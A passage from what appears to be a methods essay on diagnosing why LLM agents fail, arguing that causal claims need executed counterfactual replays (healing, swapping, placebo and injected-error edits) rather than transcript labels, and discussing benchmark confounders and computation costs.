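The case for requiring an executed counterfactual is that transcripts can easily mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined attacks on agents in a safety benchmark called ActBench. Of 9,199 attacks that led to an unsafe action, 84.9% reached the agent through a service's response, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the high share is not evidence that the route is especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show that the route made any difference.

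A method can score well on labels from transcripts by making a similar mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounder in tests of failure attribution. Canale and Soulis cite a result by Naagarajan and Streif (2026) in which always blaming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on existing tests. Its accuracy fell to near chance only on failures whose decisive step the researchers could confirm by replay. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

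The remedy that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose, changing the suspected history at a restored state, can take four forms:

| Change | In the refund run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Heal the history | Correct the agent's earlier misreading of the price | Whether the error in the text caused the failure |
| Swap the source | Present the same note as the agent's own or as another agent's | Whether authorship matters |
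| Use a placebo of equal length | Replace old messages with the same amount of harmless text | Whether length alone explains the failure |
| Inject an error | Add an outdated price to a clean conversation | Whether the error is enough to cause the failure |

Experimenters can easily overlook the need for a placebo. If they delete a long note about a clearance sale and the agent improves, the cause may be the shorter conversation rather than the loss of the note's content.

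The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. The failures in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps, so resampling every step eight times would take 528 continuations to explain one failure. Calculating exact Shapley values would take far more, because the number of combinations doubles with each step. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which improves how agents manage their context, reduces the computation by comparing successful and failed runs first and forking only when the comparison leaves the cause unclear. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a method that takes less computation by reading transcripts, as long as its developers had validated it on a representative set of failures with executed counterfactuals. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a developer looking for something to fix can start with a transcript, but a published claim about causes needs evidence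 from at least a sample of forks.

The states that an experimenter creates may also be unrealistic, as with the refund that the conversation doesn't mention and the injected errors that a simple classifier could spot. Even a precise estimate from such a state may be a poor guide to ordinary runs. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by taking runs that failed naturally and forking them just before the suspected event, because the agent then produces both the text and its consequences. For edits that have no natural version, the experimenter can at least test whether a classifier can tell the edited histories from real ones.

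Most pathwise claims can't be supported with hosted models, but claims about rates still can, given enough continuations. It helps to alternate between the agents, because if all of agent A's continuations run on Monday and all of B's on Thursday, an unannounced model update on Wednesday will look like a difference between the agents.
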